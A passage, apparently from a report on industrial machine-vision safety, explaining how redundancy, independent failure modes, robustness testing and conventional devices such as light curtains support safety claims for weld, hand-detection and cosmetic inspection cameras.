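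The German Social Accident Insurance's research institute, IFA, puts more emphasis on the design of the whole system. IFA's *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks* argues that methods based purely on data have inherent limits near the boundary between two classes. Where the image is ambiguous, only a change to the system, such as an additional sensor, can reduce the uncertainty further. For example, a lamp at another angle might make it easier to tell a faint crack from a brushing mark that looks the same in the photograph.

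Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing. Lohn explains that engineers in the car industry may build a function at the strictest safety level from two sufficiently independent parts that each meet a level two steps lower. Suppose a weld station has a camera and an ultrasonic probe, and each misses 1% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss the same defect 0.01% of the time. Testing each device for a 1% miss rate takes 300 defective welds, while testing the pair directly for a 0.01% miss rate takes 30,000.

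The saving depends on the two devices missing defects independently. If a tenth of each device's misses have a cause that affects both, the pair misses about 0.11% of defects, eleven times as many as if the misses were independent. A test on 300 welds could not detect the difference. Kaakai and Raffi make it a design principle that a monitor should not fail dangerously for the same reason as the classifier it monitors.

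Each position fits a different camera. The weld camera needs a miss rate of perhaps 0.1% to 1%, which a factory can measure on a few hundred to a few thousand defective parts, so random sampling can provide most of the evidence. The hand detector needs a miss rate too low for any practical test to verify, so its safety claim has to rest mainly on a conventional device, such as a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand interrupts a row of beams. The network can then add an earlier warning or a slower approach speed. The cosmetic camera needs only an ordinary acceptance test, because a safety certificate or a second sensor is not worth the expense.

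Robustness tests are particularly useful for checking whether redundant devices fail together. If a factory adds a second camera with its own classifier, engineers can dim the lamp and shake the line while both inspect the same cracked welds. If a 10-pixel blur makes both classifiers miss the same cracks, the factory cannot multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a crack. A probe that does not depend on light would then be a better second device than another camera.
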